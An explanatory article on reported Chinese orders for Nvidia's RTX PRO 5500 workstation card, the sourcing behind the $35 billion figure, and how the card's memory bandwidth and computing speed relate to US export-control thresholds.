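# The $35 billion Chinese order for Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards

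## What Reuters reported on 20 October 2026

On 20 October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, had ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion. Nvidia has not promised to fill the orders, and one of Reuters's sources said the company had warned partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Nvidia unveiled the card, which is made for professional desktop computers, in September 2026. It stays below the limits at which US rules require a government licence for sales to China, and it is among the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese companies can still buy.

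### The sources and the companies' answers

Reuters attributed all of the figures to unnamed people. Two people familiar with the matter gave the size of the orders, according to the agency's text, which BNN Bloomberg published in Canada as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Those two and a third person said Nvidia had told customers and partners that it could not guarantee delivery. All three asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak to the press.

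Some of the numbers have better support than others. Two sources gave the price of about $11,400 a card, and two said that orders from all Chinese customers together had passed six million. Only one person said that Nvidia could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027. Articles that repeat the figures tend to omit these differences. *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), a user-submitted article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, first describes the three-million limit as a figure published by Nvidia and only later attributes it to a source.

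None of the buyers has confirmed the order. ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, declined to comment, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Nvidia replied, complaining that the US curbs are "outdated". *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), from the small Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, adds that a spokesperson for an unnamed company acknowledged growing demand.

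Repetition by other outlets would not make the story more certain, because the evidence would still come from three people. Stan wrote that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified the report. Two other reports loosely support the story. In late September, almost a month before the Reuters story, the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *川習會進展？* that ByteDance was considering an order of one million cards. On 2 December, the technology news site The Information put total Chinese orders above ten million, according to the Korean reporter 정 (2026) in *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*. Both reports make very large orders more believable, but neither confirms the figure of three million for these three buyers.

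### The arithmetic

Three million cards at $11,400 each would cost $34.2 billion, slightly less than the reported total. For the total to exceed $35 billion at that price, the companies must have ordered at least 3.07 million cards, which fits the phrase "more than three million". But the price is approximate, and exactly three million cards would cost $35 billion at $11,667 each.

Reuters presented the $35 billion as the "potential combined value" that follows from the price and the number of cards. The total appears to be the product of those two figures, so its agreement with them is little evidence that they are correct, and an error in the price would make the total wrong too.

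Other reports gave different prices. The late-September report valued ByteDance's possible purchase of one million cards at up to $13.4 billion, or $13,400 a card, about 18% more than the Reuters price. That was a ceiling for a purchase still under consideration, so the two figures need not conflict. The Korean account gave an expected price of $11,000. At these prices, three million cards would cost between $33 billion and about $40 billion. Six million cards, the reported total for all Chinese customers, would cost $68.4 billion at the Reuters price of $11,400, which is close to the "$70 billion" in early November headlines.

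### Why an order is not money spent

An order becomes revenue for Nvidia only as it delivers the cards, and it had delivered none when the story appeared. According to Stan, Nvidia planned to send out the first samples in December and start commercial shipments between January and March 2027. The sticker price is the price per card multiplied by the number of cards in the order. It shows what the buyers would owe if every card arrived and they got no discount, rather than what they have spent.

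Several outlets confused the value of the orders with payments or list prices. The clearest case is Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, whose first sentence says the three companies reportedly "spent" over $35 billion, although the full headline also warns that Nvidia can fill only a tenth of the orders. Stan was careful about the sourcing but still wrote that the companies "are paying" about $11,400 per card. In India, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* described the total as a "list price". Nvidia had no public list price. On 21 October, according to 凤凰网, its product page showed only "coming soon" and a form for notifications. Two anonymous people said the orders specify the $11,400 price.

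In early 2025 the same three buyers asked Nvidia to ship about one million H20 chips, ideally by the end of May. The H20 was a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the export rules of the time. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, drawing on the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia, put the value of those rush orders above $12 billion. In April the US government announced that the H20 would need an export licence. This cut deliveries short, and Nvidia delivered several billion dollars' worth of chips, fewer than the companies had requested. Reporting at the time was similarly unclear about the order. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025) stated that the companies had reportedly "secured" a million chips, but that it was unclear whether all of them had arrived. For the 2026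 order, the announced obstacle is production rather than a change in the law.

The orders may also overstate how many cards the companies need. A buyer who expects a supplier to ration its goods may ask for more than it wants, hoping for a larger share. It is not known whether any of the three companies did this, but a request for three million cards is weaker evidence of demand than payment for them would be.

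### The three buyers

ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, has more than a billion users and runs the chatbot Doubao. In *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, Liu cites three people who said ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. Alibaba, an online retailer that also rents out computing power, develops the Qwen family of AI models, which users have downloaded more than three billion times, according to Free Press Journal. Tencent, which owns the messaging and payments app WeChat, has built the Hunyuan models and a chatbot called Yuanbao.

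All three companies need much of their computing power after a model is finished, because every question to a chatbot requires new calculation, and the amount grows with the number of users. Reuters's three sources said the companies want the cards mainly for this work.

### The basic concepts

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also work well for AI models. Running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at the same time.

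The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card, a GPU that fits into a standard slot in the powerful desktop computers that engineers, film studios and researchers use. Nvidia's data-centre chips, such as the H200 and B300, go into buildings full of similar chips, with very fast connections between them so that thousands can work on one task. Companies can also connect workstation cards in large numbers, but doing so raises power consumption and running costs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that US restrictions reduced the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. That category excludes workstation cards, even those bought to run AI.

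Training computes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, from a large body of data. The first stage, pre-training, takes more computing power than any other step in building a model. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. A single answer needs far less calculation than training does, and different requests can go to different cards, so inference depends less on fast links between large numbers of chips.

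A card's memory capacity and bandwidth both matter a good deal for inference. Capacity determines how large a model the card can hold. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to preliminary specifications that 凤凰网 took from Nvidia. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB and fits on one card. At two bytes each, it takes up 140 GB and needs two cards. Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. This card's bandwidth is 1,398 GB per second, so the processor needs about 0.06 seconds to read the entire memory once.

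This reading time matters because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, each roughly a short word or part of one. In the simplest kind of model, the processor has to read all the parameters again for every piece. A model that filled the card's memory could therefore produce at most about 17 pieces a second for a single user, however fast the card did the arithmetic. Operators get more out of a card by using each reading of the parameters to answer many users at once.

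An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for chips. Nvidia is barred from selling the B300 to Chinese buyers, and US officials decide on exports of the older H200 case by case. In news reports, "export-compliant" means that the RTX PRO 5500 falls below the limits and can go to China without a licence.

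### Timeline, September to early December 2026

- September: Nvidia unveiled the RTX PRO 5500.
- Late September: Taiwanese media reported that ByteDance was considering an order of one million cards.
- 28 September: China's industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their purchase plans, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).
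- 20 October: Reuters reported the orders for more than three million cards.
- 4 November: News spread that Nvidia could fill about 1% of $70 billion in Chinese orders, the subject of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*; Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put expected deliveries at tens of thousands of cards by early 2027.
- 9 November: Nvidia was limiting how much computing power its overseas cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers, reported Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.
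- 16 November: BIS began to require a licence for exports of AI chips to overseas data centres that provide large-scale computing power to Chinese companies.
- 26 November: Nvidia had reportedly halted shipments of AI chips to Southeast Asia, wrote Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.
- 2 December: The Information reported Chinese orders of more than ten million cards, and early tests in which ByteDance and other companies linked many cards to pre-train small models.
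- 2–3 December: Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would put part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services into Chinese-made chips.

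## The US limits that decide which chips China can buy

Nvidia can send a chip to China without a US licence only if the chip stays below several numerical limits. Some limits apply to how fast the chip calculates and to how much of that speed it delivers per square millimetre of silicon. BIS publishes these, so anyone can check a chip against them using its data sheet. Another limit applies to how fast the chip reads its memory. The government imposed it through a notice to Nvidia in April 2025, and the figure usually given for it, about 1,400 GB per second, comes from press reports.

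### Testing a chip against entry 3A090

The published limits appear in the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods whose export BIS restricts. The code for fast processors is 3A090, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the whole entry. An exporter starts by working out the chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

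TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Data sheets normally include that doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

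Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length puts the speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation uses the maximum speed the manufacturer claims, so running slower in real use doesn't lower a chip's score.

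The exporter then calculates how concentrated that performance is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area is the total area of only those logic dies that have non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

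What these two numbers mean depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph of 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4,800 or more | Any | .a |
| Data-centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | .a |
| Data-centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | .b |
| Data-centre | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | .b |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get below a density of 1.6, but the lithography machines that print chips cannot make a single die much larger than about 860 square millimetres. A data-centre chip on one modern die therefore has to stay under a TPP of 2,400 to escape the entry. Even then, the die must be large for the chip's speed, exceeding 719 square millimetres at a TPP of 2,300.

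A gaming or workstation chip faces only the TPP limit of 4,800, whatever its density. It can have twice the TPP of a data-centre chip, on a much smaller die. This exemption depends on how the maker designs and sells the product, and 3A090 has no test for how the buyer uses it. This matters for the Chinese order because the buyers reportedly want the cards mainly for inference. Other US rules do restrict particular uses, such as supercomputers and military work.

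Exporters can ship some chips above the thresholds without applying for a licence. BIS offers two licence exceptions, NAC and ACA, for chips of 4,800 or more that the maker did not design or market for data centres, and for data-centre chips in paragraph .b. An exporter who uses NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) for China must notify BIS before shipping. Data-centre chips in paragraph .a, which include all of Nvidia's strongest products, qualify for neither exception.

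BIS also requires chip manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that any advanced processor they export is a restricted data-centre product. They can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved chip designer or, in some cases, with proof that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption also applies to companies that package chips, but not to designers such as Nvidia.

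Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the delivery is to another country outside the United States. BIS introduced this rule in November 2023. Paragraph .a requires a licence for every country, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the newest part of that requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that this relief does not extend to Chinese companies abroad. In November 2026 BIS added a separate rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

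These thresholds have been stable. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 changed how officials judge licence applications, but it did not amend the Commerce Control List, and it uses the same definition of TPP. As of late August 2026, BIS still required applicants for licences under 3A090.a to state the total TPP of their goods.

### How a chip with fast memory got through

The entry has this form because Nvidia kept designing chips to stay within the limits of earlier versions. In August 2022 the US government told the company to stop exporting its A100 and H100 data-centre chips to China, and BIS published the restriction as a rule in October, according to Burke and Benson's timeline for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus. The 2022 rule was based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 GB per second and sold the modified chips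 in China as the A800 and H800, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and rewrote 3A090 into its current paragraphs .a and .b (Federal Register, 2023). Officials added performance density as a measure so that buyers could not simply combine many smaller data-centre chips to get equal computing power. The new limits covered the A800 and H800.

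Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. It had fewer processing cores than the H100, which kept it below the new thresholds, but it retained high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type built in stacks beside the processor. Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory, a large omission because inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The H20 was slow at arithmetic by Nvidia's standards but well suited to running trained models.

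### The April 2025 notice

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Nvidia disclosed in a filing to investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with the rest of the system. The government cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The next month, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

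BIS imposed the licence requirement by notifying a company directly rather than by changing the Commerce Control List. US rules allow it to tell an exporter that a particular shipment or product needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had urged BIS to send Nvidia such a letter under the existing rules on supercomputers. Shortly after the paper appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government had acted. The Commerce Department publicly confirmed that the H20, AMD's MI308 and "their equivalents" now required licences, but its statement gave no figures for deciding what counts as an equivalent.

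The figures surfaced in May 2025 through BenchLife, a hardware news site. As T0@st, a news editor at TechPowerUp, relayed the report, a chip needs a licence for China if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its total memory bandwidth is 1,400 GB per second or more;
- its input and output bandwidth is 1,100 GB per second or more;
- the two together come to 1,700 GB per second or more.

(The translated text has "MB" in the last line, evidently a slip, since the sum of the two could hardly have a limit a thousand times lower.)

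The reported limit of 1,400 GB per second is unpublished and comes from one news site, so it deserves some suspicion, and early accounts did not all agree with it. heise online's *Cat and mouse*, drawing on Reuters and the Chinese broker GF Securities, put the expected memory bandwidth of Nvidia's next card for China, the B40, at 1,700 to 1,800 GB per second, which would have broken the limit. Nvidia then released the card as the RTX 6000D, and several sources put its bandwidth at about 1,398 GB per second, according to Tom's Hardware. That is so close to 1,400 that Nvidia was probably aiming at that number.

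The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), an amendment to the annual defence bill proposed by Senators Banks and Warren, also contains all three figures. The drafters may have taken them from the press, so this is weaker evidence than Nvidia's own product. The proposal would have written the bandwidth limits into statute, but it was not law. BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 does not contain the 1,400 figure.

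The 1,400 GB per second limit is therefore a reported figure from a private instruction that binds Nvidia. Outsiders cannot read the exact wording or check whether BIS has since changed it. The RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second suggests that Nvidia still designs to that limit.

Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration signalled in the summer of 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again as part of its trade truce with China. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and the MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service treats these as licensed sales, so the chips still needed a licence.

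### Worked example: the GeForce RTX 5090

Nvidia advertises the AI speed of its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. The RTX 5090's figure is 3,352 at 4 bits, according to 3DTested's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*. The card's TPP is not the 13,408 that comes from multiplying 3,352 by 4.

The advertised figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity. If at least two of every four parameters in a model are zero, Nvidia's chips can skip the zeros and process the rest at up to twice the normal rate. BIS counts only the speed on dense tables of numbers, where the chip skips nothing. The advertised speed therefore has to be halved before it goes into the formula:

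3,352 ÷ 2 = 1,676 trillion operations per second

1,676 × 4 bits = a TPP of 6,704

The RTX 5090 is about 40% over the limit of 4,800. Its predecessor, the RTX 4090, exceeded the limit by 10%, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. Nvidia made a slower version of each card for China.

The RTX 5090D, the Chinese version of the newer card, is a useful check on the method because Nvidia slowed it down to comply with the rules. Nvidia limited it to 2,375 AI TOPS. Half of that, times 4, is 4,750, which is 1% below the threshold. Without the halving, the result would be 9,500, far above the threshold.

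But the RTX 5090D kept the original card's memory, which delivers 1,792 GB per second. That was allowed when the card went on sale in January 2025, since 3A090 does not limit memory bandwidth, but it was well above the reported limit of 1,400 GB per second after the April notice. Nvidia told its Chinese partners, mostly by word of mouth, that it was suspending supply, according to BenchLife. A member of a Chinese hardware forum who described the notice cautioned that it was not a ban on sales. The timing still suggests that the bandwidth limit has no exemption for gaming cards, and that a chip for China now has to satisfy both 3A090 and the bandwidth limit.

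### Worked example: the H200

The H200 is a data-centre chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. It performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, from a company that installs data-centre equipment. This is a dense speed, so it needs no halving:

989.5 × 16 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The result should be the same at 8 bits. The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100, with more and faster memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which also gives 15,832.

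At 3.3 times the limit of 4,800, the H200 falls under paragraph .a and needs a licence. Its memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second is also more than three times the reported limit from April 2025. (That the number matches the TPP threshold is a coincidence.)

The licensing route that BIS opened in January 2026 has a ceiling of 21,000, and BIS named the H200 as an example of a chip below it. Calculating from the H200's sparse speed, which is twice the dense speed, would give 31,664 and wrongly put the chip above the ceiling.

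### Present policy on the H200 and B300

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refused them by default. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow the H200 and similar products to go to approved Chinese customers, and BIS published *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) on 13 January.

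BIS's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect two days later. It replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well below both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, is only just below them.

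Nvidia's B300 does not qualify, whatever its TPP, because its memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second exceeds the limit. Exporters may still apply for a license, but applications face a presumption of denial, so news reports that call the chip barred are right about the effect.

An application to export the H200 must meet many conditions, several of which protect American buyers. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users. The total computing power of the H200s shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered one million H200s to those customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China.

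Other conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the site's security and explain how the buyer will screen remote users. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company that rents out the chips may not give the parameters of models trained on them to users not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

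Before every shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also confirm the chips' specifications. It must do the testing on US territory, but it may test only a sample from each batch. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to go to the United States first.

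An exporter who meets all these conditions can still be refused a licence, because BIS and other agencies decide each application separately. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. A card that stays below both the 3A090 thresholds and the April 2025 limits needs no application, so Nvidia has a strong reason to build one even if it is much slower than an H200.

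## How the RTX PRO 5500 fits under the limits

The RTX PRO 5500's memory is just slow enough for sale to China without a licence. Its computing speed is harder to judge. The card has as many processing units as the GeForce RTX 5090, whose computing speed is about 40% over the US limit. Nvidia has therefore either slowed the units that do AI work or is relying on an exception in the rules. The card also benefits from being a workstation product, because a data-centre chip of the same size and speed would need a licence.

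### The specifications

Nvidia put the card on its website in mid-September 2026 without a press release (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). The card uses the GB202, a large Blackwell chip also found in the RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 5000 (Tom's Hardware, *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*).

The GB202 has 192 nearly identical blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Few chips leave the factory without defects, so Nvidia switches off some blocks and sells the same design in several grades. The RTX PRO 5500 has 170 working blocks, the same number as the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Each block contains 128 CUDA cores, which are general-purpose arithmetic units, so the card has 21,760. Each block also contains four tensor cores, 680 in all, which multiply tables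 of numbers and perform most of the computation in AI.

The 84 GB of memory is GDDR7, a type made for graphics cards that is cheaper and slower than the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips. It comes in 28 modules of 3 GB on both sides of the circuit board. The memory has error correction, which stores extra check bits so that the card can detect and repair a bit flipped by accident. This matters in calculations that run for days.

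The card draws up to 600 watts, slightly more than the RTX 5090's 575. It connects through PCIe 5.0, the standard slot for expansion cards, and an operator can split it into two parts with 42 GB each, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). Each part has its own memory, cache and cores, so two users can share a card without slowing each other down or seeing each other's data. If the split is even, each part gets about 700 GB per second of bandwidth, a figure inferred from the total.

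### Two gigabytes per second to spare

Nvidia lists the card's memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB per second. That is 2 GB per second, or about 0.14%, below the reported April 2025 limit of 1,400.

Bandwidth depends on how many data lines connect the memory to the processor (the bus width, in bits) and how fast each line runs:

Bandwidth in GB per second = bus width × gigabits per second on each line ÷ 8

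The bus width is uncertain. PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards, lists 416 bits, as does ServerNews. Lilly pointed out that Nvidia's page did not mention the width and suggested that PNY might have mistyped 448.

The memory bus is probably 448 bits wide. When GDDR7 modules sit in pairs on the two sides of a board, each uses 16 data lines, so 28 modules need 28 × 16 = 448. A 416-bit bus would have room for only 26 modules, or 78 GB. The card's bandwidth also suggests 448 bits. Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), a data sheet for a related card, lists 1,597 GB per second on a 512-bit bus, or just under 25 gigabits per second on each line. The same memory speed on 448 lines gives almost exactly the RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth. The bus width is an inference that Nvidia has not confirmed.

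If it is right, Nvidia needed two changes to get below the limit. The RTX 5090's memory bus has 512 lines, each carrying 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 GB per second. Cutting the bus to 448 lines alone would have reduced the total to 1,568 GB per second, and slowing the memory alone would have reduced it to 1,597, both still above the limit. Making both changes reduces it to 1,398.

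The card also meets the other limits reported in 2025. Its PCIe connection carries about 128 GB per second, counting both directions, against a reported limit of 1,100. Adding the memory bandwidth brings the total to about 1,526 GB per second, below the combined limit of 1,700 GB per second.

### The missing speed figure

The published limit on computing speed for a workstation card is a TPP of 4,800. The TPP is twice the advertised AI TOPS, as it is for the RTX 5090, because the data sheet for the RTX PRO 5000 also measures AI TOPS in 4-bit operations with sparsity (Nvidia, 2026).

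A card therefore has to stay below 2,400 AI TOPS. The specifications that ServerNews took from Nvidia's product page do not include an AI TOPS figure for the RTX PRO 5500. Three cards with the same chip allow an estimate, on the assumption that speed rises in proportion to the number of working blocks:

- The RTX 5090 reaches 3,352 AI TOPS with 170 blocks. The same speed would give the RTX PRO 5500 a TPP of 6,704.
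- The RTX PRO 6000 reaches 4,000 with 188 blocks, according to Nvidia. Scaled down to 170, that is about 3,617 AI TOPS and a TPP of about 7,230.
- The RTX PRO 5000 reaches 2,064 with 110 blocks, according to Nvidia. Scaled up to 170, that is about 3,190 AI TOPS and a TPP of about 6,380.

The estimates differ partly because the cards run at different clock speeds. Nvidia's own figures also vary slightly. A company blog post lists the 72 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000 at 2,142 TOPS. But even the lowest estimate is a third above the limit, and the highest is about half above it, so the RTX PRO 5500 would not fit under the limit at full speed.

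Yet Tom's Hardware calls the card "fully compliant" with the US restrictions. Nvidia may have capped its AI speed to comply, as it did with the RTX 5090D, which has the same 21,760 CUDA cores as the ordinary RTX 5090 but a TPP of only 4,750.

Such a cap would only need to affect the tensor cores. CUDA cores mostly work with 32-bit numbers, and Nvidia lists 125 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the RTX PRO 6000. The TPP formula gives 125 × 32 = 4,000, so the CUDA cores stay under the limit even on this larger card. Nvidia could slow the RTX PRO 5500's tensor cores by a quarter to a third and still let the card run at full speed for graphics and simulation. Tom's Hardware wrote that the card's performance would be comparable to the RTX 5090's, but it based this on the core count, which would not reflect a cap on AI speed.

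The other explanation is that Nvidia is relying on NAC, the licence exception under which an exporter notifies BIS before shipping. The RTX PRO 5500 could then keep its full speed and ship without a licence, though it would not be below the limits.

A cap seems more likely. Nvidia slowed both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 for China rather than try the exception, and it seems to have tailored this card's memory to the bandwidth limit. But the RTX PRO 5500 is also on sale in the United States, where TechRadar found it at a reseller for $17,999, and this counts against a cap. Unless Nvidia makes two versions, American customers would be paying for tensor cores slowed down to satisfy an export rule. An official AI TOPS figure would settle the question, since 2,400 or more would mean that Nvidia is using an exception.

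### Why the workstation label matters

The GB202 has an area of about 750 square millimetres. If Nvidia has capped the card at the RTX 5090D's TPP of 4,750, its performance density is:

4,750 ÷ 750 = 6.3

At the RTX 5090's full speed, the density would be 8.9. Workstation cards face no density test. But if the RTX PRO 5500 were a data-centre product, it would need a licence with or without a cap, because both densities are above 5.92, the threshold at which a data-centre chip of this speed falls under paragraph .a.

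The card's legal status therefore depends on its being a workstation product. This conclusion is inferred from the rule and the card's estimated speed, not taken from a statement by BIS or Nvidia.

The label has some basis in the hardware, but not much. When Nvidia announced the RTX PRO Blackwell range, it listed the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000 as a data-centre GPU and the Workstation Editions as desktop GPUs. According to Nvidia's comparison, all of them have 96 GB of memory, the same PCIe connection and four monitor outputs. The clearest physical difference is that the Workstation Editions have their own fans, while the Server Edition is cooled by air that the server blows through it.

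The RTX PRO 5500 is called a "Workstation Edition", but Nvidia presents it as a card for rack-mounted workstations. These are professional computers that sit in a rack, the metal frame that also holds servers, while the user works at a desk elsewhere. TechRadar says the card is cooled by liquid or by a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the end of the card and so suits machines with several cards side by side. Both features would suit a company that wanted to fill a data centre with these cards.

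Selling a card for racks does not by itself make it a data-centre product. But the rule covers products that a company designs *or markets* for data centres, so Nvidia has to be careful about how it sells the card to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If BIS classified the card as a data-centre product, the licensing route for the H200 would probably not help, because it requires a product to have been on sale in the United States by January 2026, eight months before the RTX PRO 5500 appeared.

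### Comparison with Nvidia's other products

The table gives computing speed as TPP, calculated from Nvidia's advertised speeds where these exist. The PCIe and NVLink figures include traffic in both directions.

| Product | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Maximum power | Link between cards | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB | 1,398 | Below 4,800 if capped; about 6,400–7,200 if not | 600 W | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | $11,400 in the Chinese orders; $17,999 in the US |
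| RTX PRO 5000 | 48 or 72 GB | 1,344 | 4,128 | 300 W | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | $4,569 (48 GB) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,792 | 8,000 | 600 W | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | $8,565 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 6,704 | 575 W | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | $1,999 at launch |
| RTX PRO 6000D | 84 GB | 1,398 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | $7,000 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 | 2,368 | 400 W | NVLink, 900 GB/s | $12,000 |
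| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 | 15,832 | 700 W | NVLink, 900 GB/s | $27,000 |

The prices are only roughly comparable because they come from different dates and kinds of sale. The RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 prices are a US reseller's 2025 launch prices, listed in CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* (2025). The H20 price is the value of the early 2025 rush orders divided by the number of chips. The RTX PRO 6000D and H200 prices are those Reuters reported for Chinese buyers.

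Even so, the RTX PRO 5500 looks expensive. At $11,400, it costs a third more than the RTX PRO 6000 did at its launch in 2025, although that card has more memory, more cores and 28% more bandwidth. Memory prices have risen since then, but TechRadar judged that the RTX PRO 5500's extra 52 GB did not come close to explaining its price gap with the RTX 5090. The Chinese companies are still paying 37% less than the American reseller's asking price.

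No card in the RTX group has NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between data-centre chips, which carries about seven times as much data as a PCIe slot.

The closest relative of the RTX PRO 5500 is the RTX PRO 6000D. Nvidia made the 6000D only for China, and it was the company's first card with 84 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. The 5500 has the same amount of memory and the same bandwidth, about 1,398 GB per second. It has 170 working blocks to the 6000D's 156, which gives it 21,760 CUDA cores instead of 19,968, or 9% more. The gain for AI may be smaller. At full speed the 6000D would also have exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800, with an estimated 6,150, so if Nvidia capped both cards just under the limit, their tensor cores are about equally fast.

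The main change is in how Nvidia sells the card. The RTX PRO 6000D was a cut-down card made only for China, and Beijing rejected it in 2025. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same memory and bandwidth but is part of Nvidia's regular product line.

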